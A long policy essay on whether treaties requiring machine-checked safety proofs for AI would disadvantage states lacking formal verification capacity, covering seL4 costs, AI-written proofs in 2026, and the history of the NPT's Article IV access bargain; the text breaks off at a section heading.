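# Technology-access bargains for states that lack formal verification capacity

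## What a proof requirement would ask of a state

In a technology-access bargain, a state accepts limits on how it uses a technology and receives something in return, usually access to a safer form of it. The best-known example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, whose members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. Some researchers have proposed a rule for advanced artificial intelligence that could need a similar bargain. This *proof requirement* would allow certain AI systems into service only with a machine-checked mathematical proof that they meet an agreed safety specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do.

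Few states could meet a proof requirement on their own. Meeting it takes people who can write specifications and proofs, software tools, computing power, and institutions to run the process. These make up a state's *verification capacity*. Most of the world's capacity is in a small number of countries and firms, so a treaty that required proofs might divide its members much as the NPT divided nuclear from non-nuclear states. How serious that danger is depends on what a proof consists of and which parts of the work a state has to do itself.

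*Formal verification* means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a model of a system meets a stated specification. Diplomats use the word "verification" differently. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) uses it for a state's ability to tell whether other states are complying with an agreement. A treaty with a proof requirement would need both kinds of verification.

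### A controller and its proof

Take a device that keeps some quantity x close to zero, for instance the deviation of a power grid's frequency from its target. At each tick of a clock, x changes by the rule

next x = 0.5x + u

Half of the old deviation decays on its own, and the controller adds an adjustment u, which the hardware limits to between −0.4 and 0.4. The specification is that x stays between −1 and 1.

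The proof is short. If x is between −1 and 1 now, then 0.5x is between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding u shifts that by at most 0.4, so the next x is at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 in size, which is within the limits. The same reasoning applies to every later tick, so a system that starts within the limits never leaves them.

The proof covers every starting value, including the infinitely many that a tester would leave untried even after trying a million. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview on the site of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), programme director David Dalrymple similarly contrasts code that passes its tests with code that has a proof for every case. The proof also doesn't depend on how the controller chooses u, so it would be the same whether a thermostat or a neural network of any size made the choice.

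Suppose the engineers measured badly and the true coefficient is 0.7. Every step of the proof still follows from the one before, and a computer would still accept it. But the proof is about the model, and the real system can go from x = 1 to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. Even if x starts at zero, with u stuck at 0.4 it takes the values 0.4, 0.68, 0.876 and then 1.013, which is over the limit on the fourth tick.

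The rule with the 0.5 coefficient is a small *world model*, the mathematical description of a system's surroundings that a proof assumes to be accurate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recommends that world models err on the side of caution where feasible. Here an engineer could have proved the result for every coefficient from 0 to 0.6, since 0.6 + 0.4 is exactly 1, though even that margin would not have covered 0.7. The paper also suggests monitoring the system in service for signs that the model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. With u at zero, x should fall from 0.8 to 0.4 in one tick, so a reading of 0.56 would reveal the error before anything broke.

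### Five tasks, and what a state can leave to others

Someone has to write the specification, model the world, find the proof, check it, and confirm that the system in service is the one the proof describes. For a large system these are five separate jobs, and people in different countries may do them.

Finding the proof takes the rarest skill, but it is also the safest task to delegate. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that anyone can validate a proof without trusting the AI that found it. A state could accept a proof from a foreign firm or a rival government, because a false one would fail the check. But the state would depend on others being willing to find the proof, and to find a new one whenever a change to the system breaks the old proof.

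Checking a proof takes less work than producing one. The program that does it, the *proof checker*, can be very small. According to the summary of a talk by Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, it is 300 lines of Python, which a few competent programmers in a ministry could read in full. A state that runs the check itself doesn't have to trust the honesty and competence of others, but it still has to trust the program, because a soundness bug, a flaw that lets a tool accept a false statement as proved, would defeat the purpose of checking.

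The specification is harder to delegate, mostly because it depends on a state's own circumstances and values. Suppose a state's older equipment fails when x exceeds 0.5. The controller above can take x from 0.5 to 0.65, so a certificate for the limit of 1 is true but doesn't show that this equipment is safe. For AI systems, choosing the limits means deciding whose losses count and how much risk is tolerable. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at ARIA, Ammann treats it as an open problem how to make such choices legitimate in the eyes of the people they affect. A state that leaves these choices to others has to trust that a foreign definition of harm includes the harms its own population would suffer.

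World models are the hardest component to transfer between countries. A supplier may correctly measure a value of 0.5 on its own grid and sell the controller to a country where the value is 0.7. Foreign experts can write the equations, but somebody with local knowledge has to provide the measurements and notice when they are no longer accurate. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. A state with no one able to audit these will gain less than it might hope from proofs that are easy to produce.

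The last thing to check is whether the proof matches the machine. An inspector could open the controller and see whether the hardware holds u to 0.4, but could not check an AI model running in a foreign data centre this way. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss running a model inside a protected area of a chip, so that inspectors can establish that the code and weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) are the same in evaluation and deployment. They warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They think states could monitor AI in data centres within a few years if they make a serious effort, using purpose-built hardware and a data centre that all sides have inspected. Until then, a state that cannot inspect for itself relies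 on the host or on somebody else's inspectors.

### Where the idea came from and where it stands

Tegmark and Omohundro set out the strict version of a proof requirement in September 2023. They compared it to drug approval, in which a company has to satisfy government-appointed experts before it sells a medicine. A developer of potentially harmful AI would similarly have to show that its system meets safety standards before deploying it. Enforcement would be automatic, because the law would require providers of powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only programs with a valid proof. They expected these programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings they considered too messy to verify easily. AI would discover useful methods, and the code would implement them and carry its own proof.

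"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, whose 17 authors included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a broader requirement. Above some threshold of risk, the developer would have to show that a system is safe, either with a strict proof or with a bound on the probability of harm. The paper also argued that parties who hardly trust one another could still rely on a proof certificate, much as some nuclear treaties became possible because each side could check on the other. This assumes that all parties can audit the specification, which is easy for states with strong computer science departments but not possible for a state without verification capacity.

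Later proposals gave proofs a smaller role. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay rewritten in March 2025, Aguirre (2023) proposes that an international agency cap the computation that goes into AI, with provable safety guarantees as a possible reason to raise the cap. In a November 2024 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, Scher and Thiergart list "Provably Safe AI" among dozens of mechanisms that a treaty might use. They rate its feasibility as medium and estimate that it is 3 to 15 years away, or between 2027 and 2039. They made that estimate before much of the recent progress in AI-written proofs.

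A proof requirement remains a researchers' proposal. ARIA, one of the institutions that did most to promote it, began a programme in 2024 to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that check for mathematical guarantees. In May 2026 Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on such a workflow had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with secure software.

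### What anyone can prove about a large neural network

As of 2026, according to Ammann, a direct proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable may be out of reach, because the system has too many possible states and its parts interact too closely. She sees more promise in certificates, which are compact mathematical objects whose existence implies the property and which are much easier to check than to find. In the small example, the interval from −1 to 1 is the certificate. Once somebody proposes it, one line of arithmetic confirms that the system cannot leave it in a single tick. For a real grid, engineers would train a neural network to supply the certificate and use a small checker to test it.

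Engineers can also avoid reasoning about the network at all. They can add a monitor that hands control to a simple backup when something looks wrong, and then certify the combination. The cap on u works on a similar principle. Tegmark now favours another approach, in which networks write formally verified code and never go into service themselves.

None of this applies to a general-purpose language model used by millions of people. The ARIA thesis lists example applications ranging from compilers and medical devices to vaccine supply chains, but no such model. Its output has no obvious equivalent of the 0.4 limit, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are hard to define formally. A treaty that required a proof of harmlessness for such a model today would in practice ban it in rich and poor states alike. The complaint about unequal treatment starts to apply once some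 states can produce the proofs and others cannot, which is already true for software and may soon be true for controllers.

### The objection and three possible answers

Set out in steps, the objection to a proof requirement runs as follows.

1. The people and tools that can produce proofs about complex systems sit in a few countries and firms.
2. A treaty allows certain AI systems into service only with a checked proof.
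3. A state without verification capacity cannot produce the proofs, so it can use those systems only if a foreign government or firm certifies them.
4. The treaty now has two classes of member, one that issues certificates and one that applies for them.
5. Members of the second class carry the full restrictions but hold only *revocable access*, which the supplier can withdraw after they have accepted their obligations.
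6. States that foresee this refuse to sign, or leave later, and developers who want to avoid the requirement move to their territory.

Step 3 is weaker than it looks, because a state can let others find a proof and then check it at home. The state would still depend on others for the specification, the world model and confirmation that the deployed system is the one the proof covers. Step 4 also fits the NPT imperfectly, because the treaty defines its two classes in its text, whereas a state can move between classes by acquiring verification capacity, if it can fund the work and retain the staff.

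Step 6 is a matter of political judgement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that a coalition led by the United States and China could get nearly every other state to join by offering access to AI infrastructure and holding sanctions in reserve. They may be right that most states would sign. But they also hold that a halt to dangerous AI works only if it extends to all countries, and they note that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the NPT and that North Korea did so after leaving it. Since the halt could fail if states stay out or leave, the coalition has reason to care whether poorer members think the terms are fair.

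Three kinds of bargain could make the terms more attractive. The simplest is an *access promise*, a commitment to let states that accept limits use a technology they cannot make themselves. The supplier ships the controller with its certificate and does most of the work, so the recipient benefits quickly but stays dependent. *Capacity building* means providing training, money and equipment so that a state can do a task itself. The supplier would pay for local engineers to learn how to measure the coefficient and write their own limits. The third kind, *shared verification infrastructure*, consists of tools, data or services for checking compliance that all members own or may use on equal terms, such as an open proof checker under joint management. It removes the need to trust one supplier's tools, but a checker cannot detect that a value of 0.5 should have been 0.7. A treaty could combine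 the three and add *mutual recognition*, in which one state accepts another's certificates without repeating the evaluation.

No published treaty draft appears to combine a proof requirement with an offer of access to technology. The preamble to the draft by Scher and colleagues follows the NPT in seeking to preserve access to the benefits of AI, and the draft allows only parties to operate the more powerful chips. But its conditions are limits on research and computation, including a ban on training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) likewise pairs a limit on computation with a commitment to work towards distributing the benefits of safe AI globally.

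*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most rely on computation thresholds, with evaluations and audits above them. It mentions formal proofs once, as evidence developers might offer in the longer term that a system is safe. Inducements for states behind the frontier appear separately, under benefit sharing and trade, as does a suggestion that regional AI safety institutes could serve countries without the expertise to audit models. Scher and Thiergart consider provable safety as a treaty mechanism but leave benefit sharing outside their scope. Anyone judging the objection must therefore take the effort and expense of proof from computer science, and the record of comparable offers from older treaties and certification schemes.

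## Who can do formal verification, from seL4 to AI-written proofs

The objection starts from the claim that the people and tools for formal verification are concentrated in a few countries and firms. For most of the field's history, this was true at least of the people, because proofs took so much skilled labour. The best-documented case is seL4, a kernel that researchers in Australia proved correct in 2009. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another.

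### What the seL4 proof cost

In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code. Its proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calculates that this is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day per line of code. The team wrote the proof in Isabelle, one of several *proof assistants*. People write definitions and proofs in these programs, and a proof checker confirms each step.

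In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe what the seL4 team proved. The team first proved functional correctness, which means that the C code can do only what an abstract specification allows. This rules out buffer overflows and code injection, for example. But a kernel could match its specification and still leak secrets, if the specification allowed it. The researchers therefore proved security properties of the specification as well: a program cannot change data without permission, learn what a separated program is doing, or take away another program's resources. They also extended the result from the C code to the binary code that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translates between them.

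These proofs depend on a model of the hardware that leaves out the processor's caches, the boot process and the passage of time, so they don't rule out an attacker who learns secrets by measuring how long operations take. Some practical evidence suggests that the guarantees matter anyway. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, testers received full control of a Linux system running on top of seL4 in an unmanned helicopter. They could not break out of it to affect the rest of the aircraft, though they had successfully attacked the programme's vehicles in their original form.

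Klein and colleagues estimate that seL4 cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering, but less than conventional certification for high-assurance software. A second attempt would be cheaper. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites the seL4 team's estimate that it would take 8 person-years, which many middle-income states could afford if they could find the people.

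Size is a bigger obstacle. In the seL4 project, the length of the specification grew in proportion to the length of the code, and the length of a proof grew with roughly the square of the size of the statement to prove. The essay combines these findings into a rule of thumb:

effort = 20 person-years × (lines of code / 10,000)²

By this rule, a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years. Linux, with about 40 million lines, would take 128 million person-years, even starting from the lower figure of 8 person-years. Evidence for the rule is limited. A wider study of the public archive of Isabelle proofs found the square relation in only about 50 of some 200 entries, although software verification was well represented among those 50. Klein and colleagues regard the rule as a promising indicator but not yet as a way to estimate the effort a project will take.

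Proofs also need upkeep, because every new feature needs its own proof and may break existing ones. Klein and colleagues describe continual updates for new features and new processors, and by their count the proofs had grown to more than 600,000 lines, including the later security results. They analysed the cost of the initial proof but left maintenance for later work. As a rough estimate, if the square rule also holds for additions, adding 1,000 lines to a 10,000-line kernel would raise the total effort from 20 to 24.2 person-years, or about a fifth more work for a tenth more code. If a state pays for a proof but doesn't budget for upkeep, the proof will soon no longer apply to the software the state is running.

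### A small field in a few rich countries

Even a rich state can lose this capacity. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* lists five of its six authors as affiliated with Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. In 2021 CSIRO disbanded the group behind seL4 as it shifted its priorities towards AI. The work continued because many of the researchers also had posts at the University of New South Wales, and because the kernel and its proofs were open source. Australia therefore kept much of the expertise when it lost the public programme, but a country with one such group and no university to employ its researchers might have lost both.

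The main proof assistants come from Europe and the United States. Researchers in Cambridge and Munich developed Isabelle. Rocq, until recently called Coq, comes from Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft's research lab in the United States and now works for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which uses formal methods on its own cloud software. Anyone can download all three for free, so the objection is weak when applied to the tools, but stronger when applied to who employs the specialists and who funds the work.

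Much of the funding is American. DARPA paid for the helicopter project, and Galois, a verification company in Oregon, works largely on US government research. In August 2026 a US government laboratory held a workshop on formal methods for AI in national security and critical infrastructure (agenda in Idaho National Laboratory, *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions*, 2026). In Britain, ARIA's programme provides funding. People also move between these institutions. Kathleen Fisher, who had led the helicopter programme at DARPA, was ARIA's incoming chief executive in November 2025.

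Kleppmann suggests that a few hundred people worldwide can write proofs like seL4's, but calls the number a wild guess. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) invited 170 prominent experts from most countries with notable activity in the field, and 130 replied. The questionnaire did not ask where they worked, so the results have no breakdown by country. The answers revealed at least four different ideas of what formal methods are, so any census would also have to decide whom to count. The organisers worried about the supply of new people. Many universities were cutting back formal methods courses, probably because they considered them too difficult, and companies were moving engineers trained in formal methods to other work, especially AI.

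Research communities outside Europe, North America and Australia vary widely in strength. China can hardly count as a state without capacity, since in 2025 the company DeepSeek released a downloadable model built to write Lean proofs. In India, Tata Consultancy Services developed VeriAbs, an automatic program verifier that has won categories in the field's annual competition. Brazil has held a yearly meeting on formal methods since 1998, and de Moura took his doctorate in Rio de Janeiro. Willem Visser, who worked on a well-known verifier for Java programs at NASA, was a professor at Stellenbosch in South Africa before he too joined AWS. These are only individual cases, but they suggest that training people is only part of the problem, because the employers who most want them are abroad.

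### What AI has changed

Until very recently, even AI-assisted proofs needed an expert on hand. When the coding agent Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described it as surprisingly good at individual proof steps but said it needed a human project manager. In July 2025, engineers at Category Labs, a blockchain company, spent four person-weeks proving by hand that accounts on their network could always pay their fees. The company later wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if AI agents could now do over 95% of that proof. If that expectation is right, about a day of human work would remain.

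In December 2025, Kleppmann argued that for most software, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of proving that there are none, partly because users suffer from the bugs while developers pay for the proofs. Cheap proofs would reverse that comparison and increase demand for verification. Language models also suit the work unusually well, since the proof checker rejects any step they make up. He expected the process to become fully automatic within a few years. If proofs were required, a system without one could not run at all, so a fall in their price would matter most to the states least able to pay.

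A large test of his prediction came less than a year later. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented joint work with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program vast numbers of generated inputs to see if any of them makes it crash.

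EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that a team restated 239 fuzz tests as mathematical properties. Each property requires the program to exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's proof checker confirmed them. The project took a few weeks.

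Claude's proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, with around 600,000 lines for one small program of 18,000 machine instructions. That program alone needed about as many lines as all the seL4 proofs that Klein and colleagues counted. But Claude proved much less about each program. The seL4 team showed that the kernel does what its specification describes, whereas a library that always returned the wrong answer could still pass Claude's test as long as it never crashed.

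The guarantee also applies only to single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget, running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. RISC-V is an open design much less common in computers and phones than Intel's or ARM's. Because the proofs are about compiled code, a version compiled for another processor would need a new proof. The model also doesn't cover problems with code that a program loads while running or with malfunctioning hardware.

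Within these limits, the work was immediately useful. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In two further projects, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard, and wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language with a proof that it behaves like the standard version, CPython. The team then ran 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases. This comparison mattered because the proof relied on a written description of Python's behaviour, which could have been wrong.

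Claude found the proofs itself, but people had done much of the specifying in advance. The libraries' maintainers had written the fuzz tests over many years, and the team converted them automatically. Fifteen people are credited on the work, including Nickolai Zeldovich, who had helped build FSCQ, a file system that researchers verified before AI could write proofs. Even if all fifteen had worked on nothing else for six weeks, the total would be under two person-years, about a tenth of what seL4 took. That total excludes computing costs and whatever the team had built beforehand, and a newcomer would have to provide for both.

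Recent forecasts look too cautious. The essay on cyber resilience forecast that AI would speed up verification by a factor of 3 to 10 over the next few years. It named zlib, with 55,000 lines of code, as a candidate for a major project. By its formula, the proof would take about 600 person-years unaided, or 60 with a tenfold speed-up. The proof of the Linux kernel's version took weeks, though that version is smaller than the full library, so the comparison is loose.

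Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Mathematicians had been working on this since 2024 and expected it to take years. Ganglani's *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code verified the protocol behind the Signal messaging service with 6 million lines of Lean. He adds that the result does not support the claim that Signal has no bugs.

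### Does the gap close or move?

If proofs become cheap everywhere, the first step of the objection no longer holds. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A state can run a downloadable model on its own machines, and no supplier can take it back. The French company Mistral has released Leanstral, a model for writing verified code. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI makes verification easier for people who are not experts. Galois sells verification, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the results of 2026 support it.

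A delay of a few months also matters less for proofs than for most uses of AI, because a ministry with a slower model would get the same certificate a little later. Having less computing power may also be a smaller handicap than it sounds. If effort grows with the square of the code's length, a state with a tenth of the computing power could still verify programs about a third as long, because the square root of 10 is a little over 3. That figure is uncertain, since the square rule comes from proofs that people wrote and may not hold for Claude's.

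Alternatively, the gap may come to depend on who has the strongest models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind produced the largest proofs of 2026, and SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic used an internal research model for Fermat's Last Theorem. Raschka's three-month figure is measured from models that anyone can pay to use, so it leaves out the lead of companies' unreleased models. It also comes from general benchmarks, and writing half a million lines of coherent proof may be harder for a downloadable model than its average score suggests.

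Even Britain has chosen to rely on these companies for the search. ARIA had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop AI for its proof tools. In November 2025 it cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed, because Dalrymple expected frontier models to acquire most of the needed skills anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that he would have picked no winner. The agency put its effort into an open toolkit instead. This was a sensible use of public money, and it would be for a poorer state too. But a government that makes this choice depends on foreign firms continuing to sell access, or on somebody continuing to publish good downloadable models.

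The gap could also shift to having people who can state what a system should do. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, think this has already happened (*The proof is in the spec*, 2026). They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had a Claude model formalise one of the company's software packages and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Experts also get specifications wrong. The cyber resilience essay cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an AWS encryption library.

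Reading a foreign specification takes more than general training, because the field has no common language. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* complains of dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of C and of related models of memory and parallel execution. An official trained to audit specifications in one framework might be unable to judge a certificate from a supplier who used another.

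Still, writing specifications should be easier to learn than writing proofs. Kleppmann considers it far quicker to write a specification than to write a proof by hand, and he expects AI to help by translating between formal and ordinary language, though some subtleties may be lost. The difficulty also depends on the property being specified. "Does not crash" means the same in every country, so a state can adopt that specification unchanged. But limits for a power grid or for harm from an AI system are local choices, and easier proofs don't help a state make them. Most likely, the gap will nearly close for common properties of ordinary software and stay open where the specification or the world model has to be local. A proof requirement for advanced AI would mostly fall into the second category.

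A university in a country without a verification industry could test this by trying to verify the programs that Claude verified, using a downloadable model on hardware its government could afford. Anthropic is publishing some of its proofs, the specifications of programs that Claude failed to verify, and parts of the underlying machinery, and has invited others to check them. If the university verified most of the programs at a modest cost, access to frontier models would hardly matter for this kind of work. If it verified only the smallest, or needed a data centre, the objection would still hold, but the country would lack computing power rather than expertise.

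Specification needs a separate trial, because success with ready-made properties would reveal little about skill in specification. Engineers from a national grid operator could receive a controller with a valid proof and a few deliberate errors in the specification or the world model, such as a limit that is too loose for their equipment. The number of errors they caught, with and without AI assistance, would indicate whether the state could accept foreign proofs safely. The trial would be worth repeating after two years of software updates, when some of the trained engineers would have left for better-paid jobs.

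## Access in exchange for restraint under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Teaching a state's engineers to write specifications takes years, but a supplier can start to keep a promise of access with its first shipment. The NPT is the longest-running test of such a promise. Nearly every state has joined it, and several proposals for AI treaties copy it.

### The terms

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in UNODA's official text, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has exploded a nuclear device since then.

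Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from handing over nuclear weapons or helping others make them, and Article II bars the other parties from receiving or making them. Article III requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

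Article IV sets out what the non-nuclear-weapon states get in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. Its first paragraph protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II. This right mainly protects them from interference. In the second paragraph, all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Parties in a position to do so must also help develop those uses, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states and with consideration for the needs of developing areas.

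The second paragraph of Article IV is hard to enforce because it sets no quantity, price or timetable and names nobody to rule on a complaint. Each supplier can decide for itself how much exchange is possible. Only the first paragraph mentions Articles I and II, so some developing countries later argued that the duty to share had no non-proliferation limit. Suppliers replied that this went against the whole purpose of the treaty. The Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev describes the dispute in his account of the talks, available in translation from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2017).

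Two other articles are part of the bargain. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, again without a date. Article V offered non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for uses such as digging canals, at a price that excluded research costs. This offer proved worthless. The United States dropped its own programme in 1973, partly because it saw no economic use for such explosions, and Timerbaev writes that no state ever officially asked for one. Negotiators who offer access to a particular technology risk finding that nobody wants it ten years later.

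### From Atoms for Peace to Article IV

The offer of access came well before the demand for restraint. In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) warned the UN General Assembly that the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons would eventually spread, possibly to all states. He proposed that the governments principally involved contribute uranium and fissile material to a bank run by a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and electricity for "power-starved areas", and he did not ask the recipients to renounce weapons in return. He thought the scheme could start small, before disputes over worldwide inspection were settled.

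The IAEA opened in 1957, but the bank never became important. Most technology moved through bilateral agreements. Canada, for example, supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water for it.

The first drafts of a non-proliferation treaty, which Washington and Moscow submitted in 1965, had no article on peaceful uses. The Soviet Union mainly wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, and the United States wanted to protect its arrangements with its NATO allies. Walker (2020) remarks in *Editor's Note*, an introduction to a selection of British documents, that the negotiators paid little attention to Articles IV and VI, considering how much members have argued about them since.

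The states that pressed for Article IV were about to give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons, and many of them were rich. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recorded their demands in a confidential history of the talks, ACDA (2025). West Germany feared losing the civilian by-products of military research. Italy wanted to know whether it could still take part in a European plant for separating uranium and buy American fuel for a nuclear-powered warship. Japan thought the IAEA's inspections were intrusive enough to endanger its industry. Brazil's foreign minister accused the superpowers of trying to deny developing countries a technology of their own.

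In May 1967 the Americans accepted a short Soviet draft of the article, and the two governments presented it that August. It protected the right to peaceful use and a right to take part in exchanges of information, but it did not oblige anyone to supply anything. Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had just asked the nuclear powers to go further and sell fissile material to non-nuclear states below the world price, with part of the payments going to a UN fund for developing countries. Washington thought this "too high a price to pay" for the non-nuclear states' adherence, according to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), and Moscow disliked it too.

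Mexico did more than any other state to change the text. In Timerbaev's account, its delegate Jorge Castañeda argued that technical help should be a legal duty of the nuclear powers and a right of everyone else. He argued that non-nuclear states would be permanently giving up experiments they might otherwise have carried out, so it was only fair that they receive the scientific benefits in return. Mexico was trying to save the treaty. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum for Presidential Approval* (1968), the president instructed the delegation to modify the text so that more states would support it.

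The two powers gave way in stages. They partly met the Mexican request in January 1968. They refused an Italian amendment that would have guaranteed a supply of fissile material, saying the existing wording already covered it. By June the article extended the exchange to equipment and materials and mentioned the needs of developing areas. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, complained that the "ransom" for non-nuclear signatures was getting out of control.

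### Did the promise win members?

The best evidence that Article IV helped win support for the treaty is the rise in votes after it was reworded. On 13 May 1968 the American and Soviet delegations counted likely votes in the General Assembly and found that only 60 to 80 states would support their resolution endorsing the treaty. Two days later they agreed on what the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calls "cosmetic changes", intended to win votes without affecting the substance. They reworded the second paragraph of Article IV, along with passages on disarmament, peaceful explosions and the use of force. The new version attracted 20 more sponsors, 13 of them Latin American. On 12 June the Assembly approved it by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, which was 15 to 35 more votes in favour than the delegations had counted a month earlier.

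Article IV does not explain every vote for the resolution, because several changes came at once and both powers were lobbying hard throughout. Some states also wanted things that the changes did not deliver. García Robles (1968), in *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles*, told his government that Argentina and Brazil would not support a treaty that banned peaceful explosions. Voting for the resolution did not commit a state to join the treaty. Israel voted in favour and has never signed. South Africa agreed to support the resolution but did not join the treaty until 1991, by which time it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons.

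For states that could realistically have built weapons, security mattered more than access to civil technology. The West Germans asked the American president to declare that NATO would continue. The Australians wanted to know exactly how far they could go towards a bomb without breaking the treaty, so that they would not be behind if India or Japan suddenly withdrew. American officials answered by pointing to their alliance with Australia. In reply to an American appeal, Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, said his country could not bind itself for 25 years while hostile neighbours surrounded it. Civil technology came up in some of these conversations, mostly in assurances that existing programmes could continue.

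American officials knew that the treaty alone would not stop members from building nuclear weapons. In a declassified paper included in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, a State Department analyst warned that a member could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", then withdraw and quickly build a weapon. He recommended that the United States keep a presence around the world so that vulnerable countries would not feel pressure to build the bomb.

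American pressure to join the treaty had uneven results. Ghana, Kenya and other African states resented being asked to endorse a treaty South Africa was not prepared to sign. Washington tried what ACDA calls a "hard-sell" approach on India, expecting it to sign once it was isolated, but India has never signed. Article IV probably mattered most to states that had neither the means to build a weapon nor a powerful ally. These states gave up little by signing, and their governments could point to the promise of peaceful nuclear technology as a benefit.

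### India's charge of discrimination

India wanted international controls to apply to all parties to the treaty. It also told the Americans that the nuclear powers should stop producing fissile material for weapons if they denied others even peaceful explosions. The two superpowers refused. China qualified as a nuclear-weapon state because it had exploded its first device in 1964, before the treaty's cut-off date, while India could join only as a non-nuclear state. On 18 April 1968 a cabinet committee in Delhi decided against signing, and Indian governments have called the treaty discriminatory ever since.

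This is an accurate description of the text, but the usual reply is that states without weapons also need protection from one another. ACDA defended compulsory inspections partly because they would remove suspicions between non-nuclear rivals such as Egypt and Israel. Nigeria disliked several provisions but concluded that African states should sign to guarantee a nuclear-free Africa. A state in Nigeria's position benefited from its neighbours' restraint even if nobody delivered a reactor. The reply did little to persuade India, because the treaty let China, a neighbour India had fought in 1962, keep its weapons.

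A poor state's interest in a proof requirement would similarly depend on the danger from unproved AI systems. If those systems endanger people in neighboring countries, the state gains from the rule even if it never receives any technology, but if the danger seems remote, it will judge the treaty mainly by what it is offered.

### How suppliers narrowed the promise

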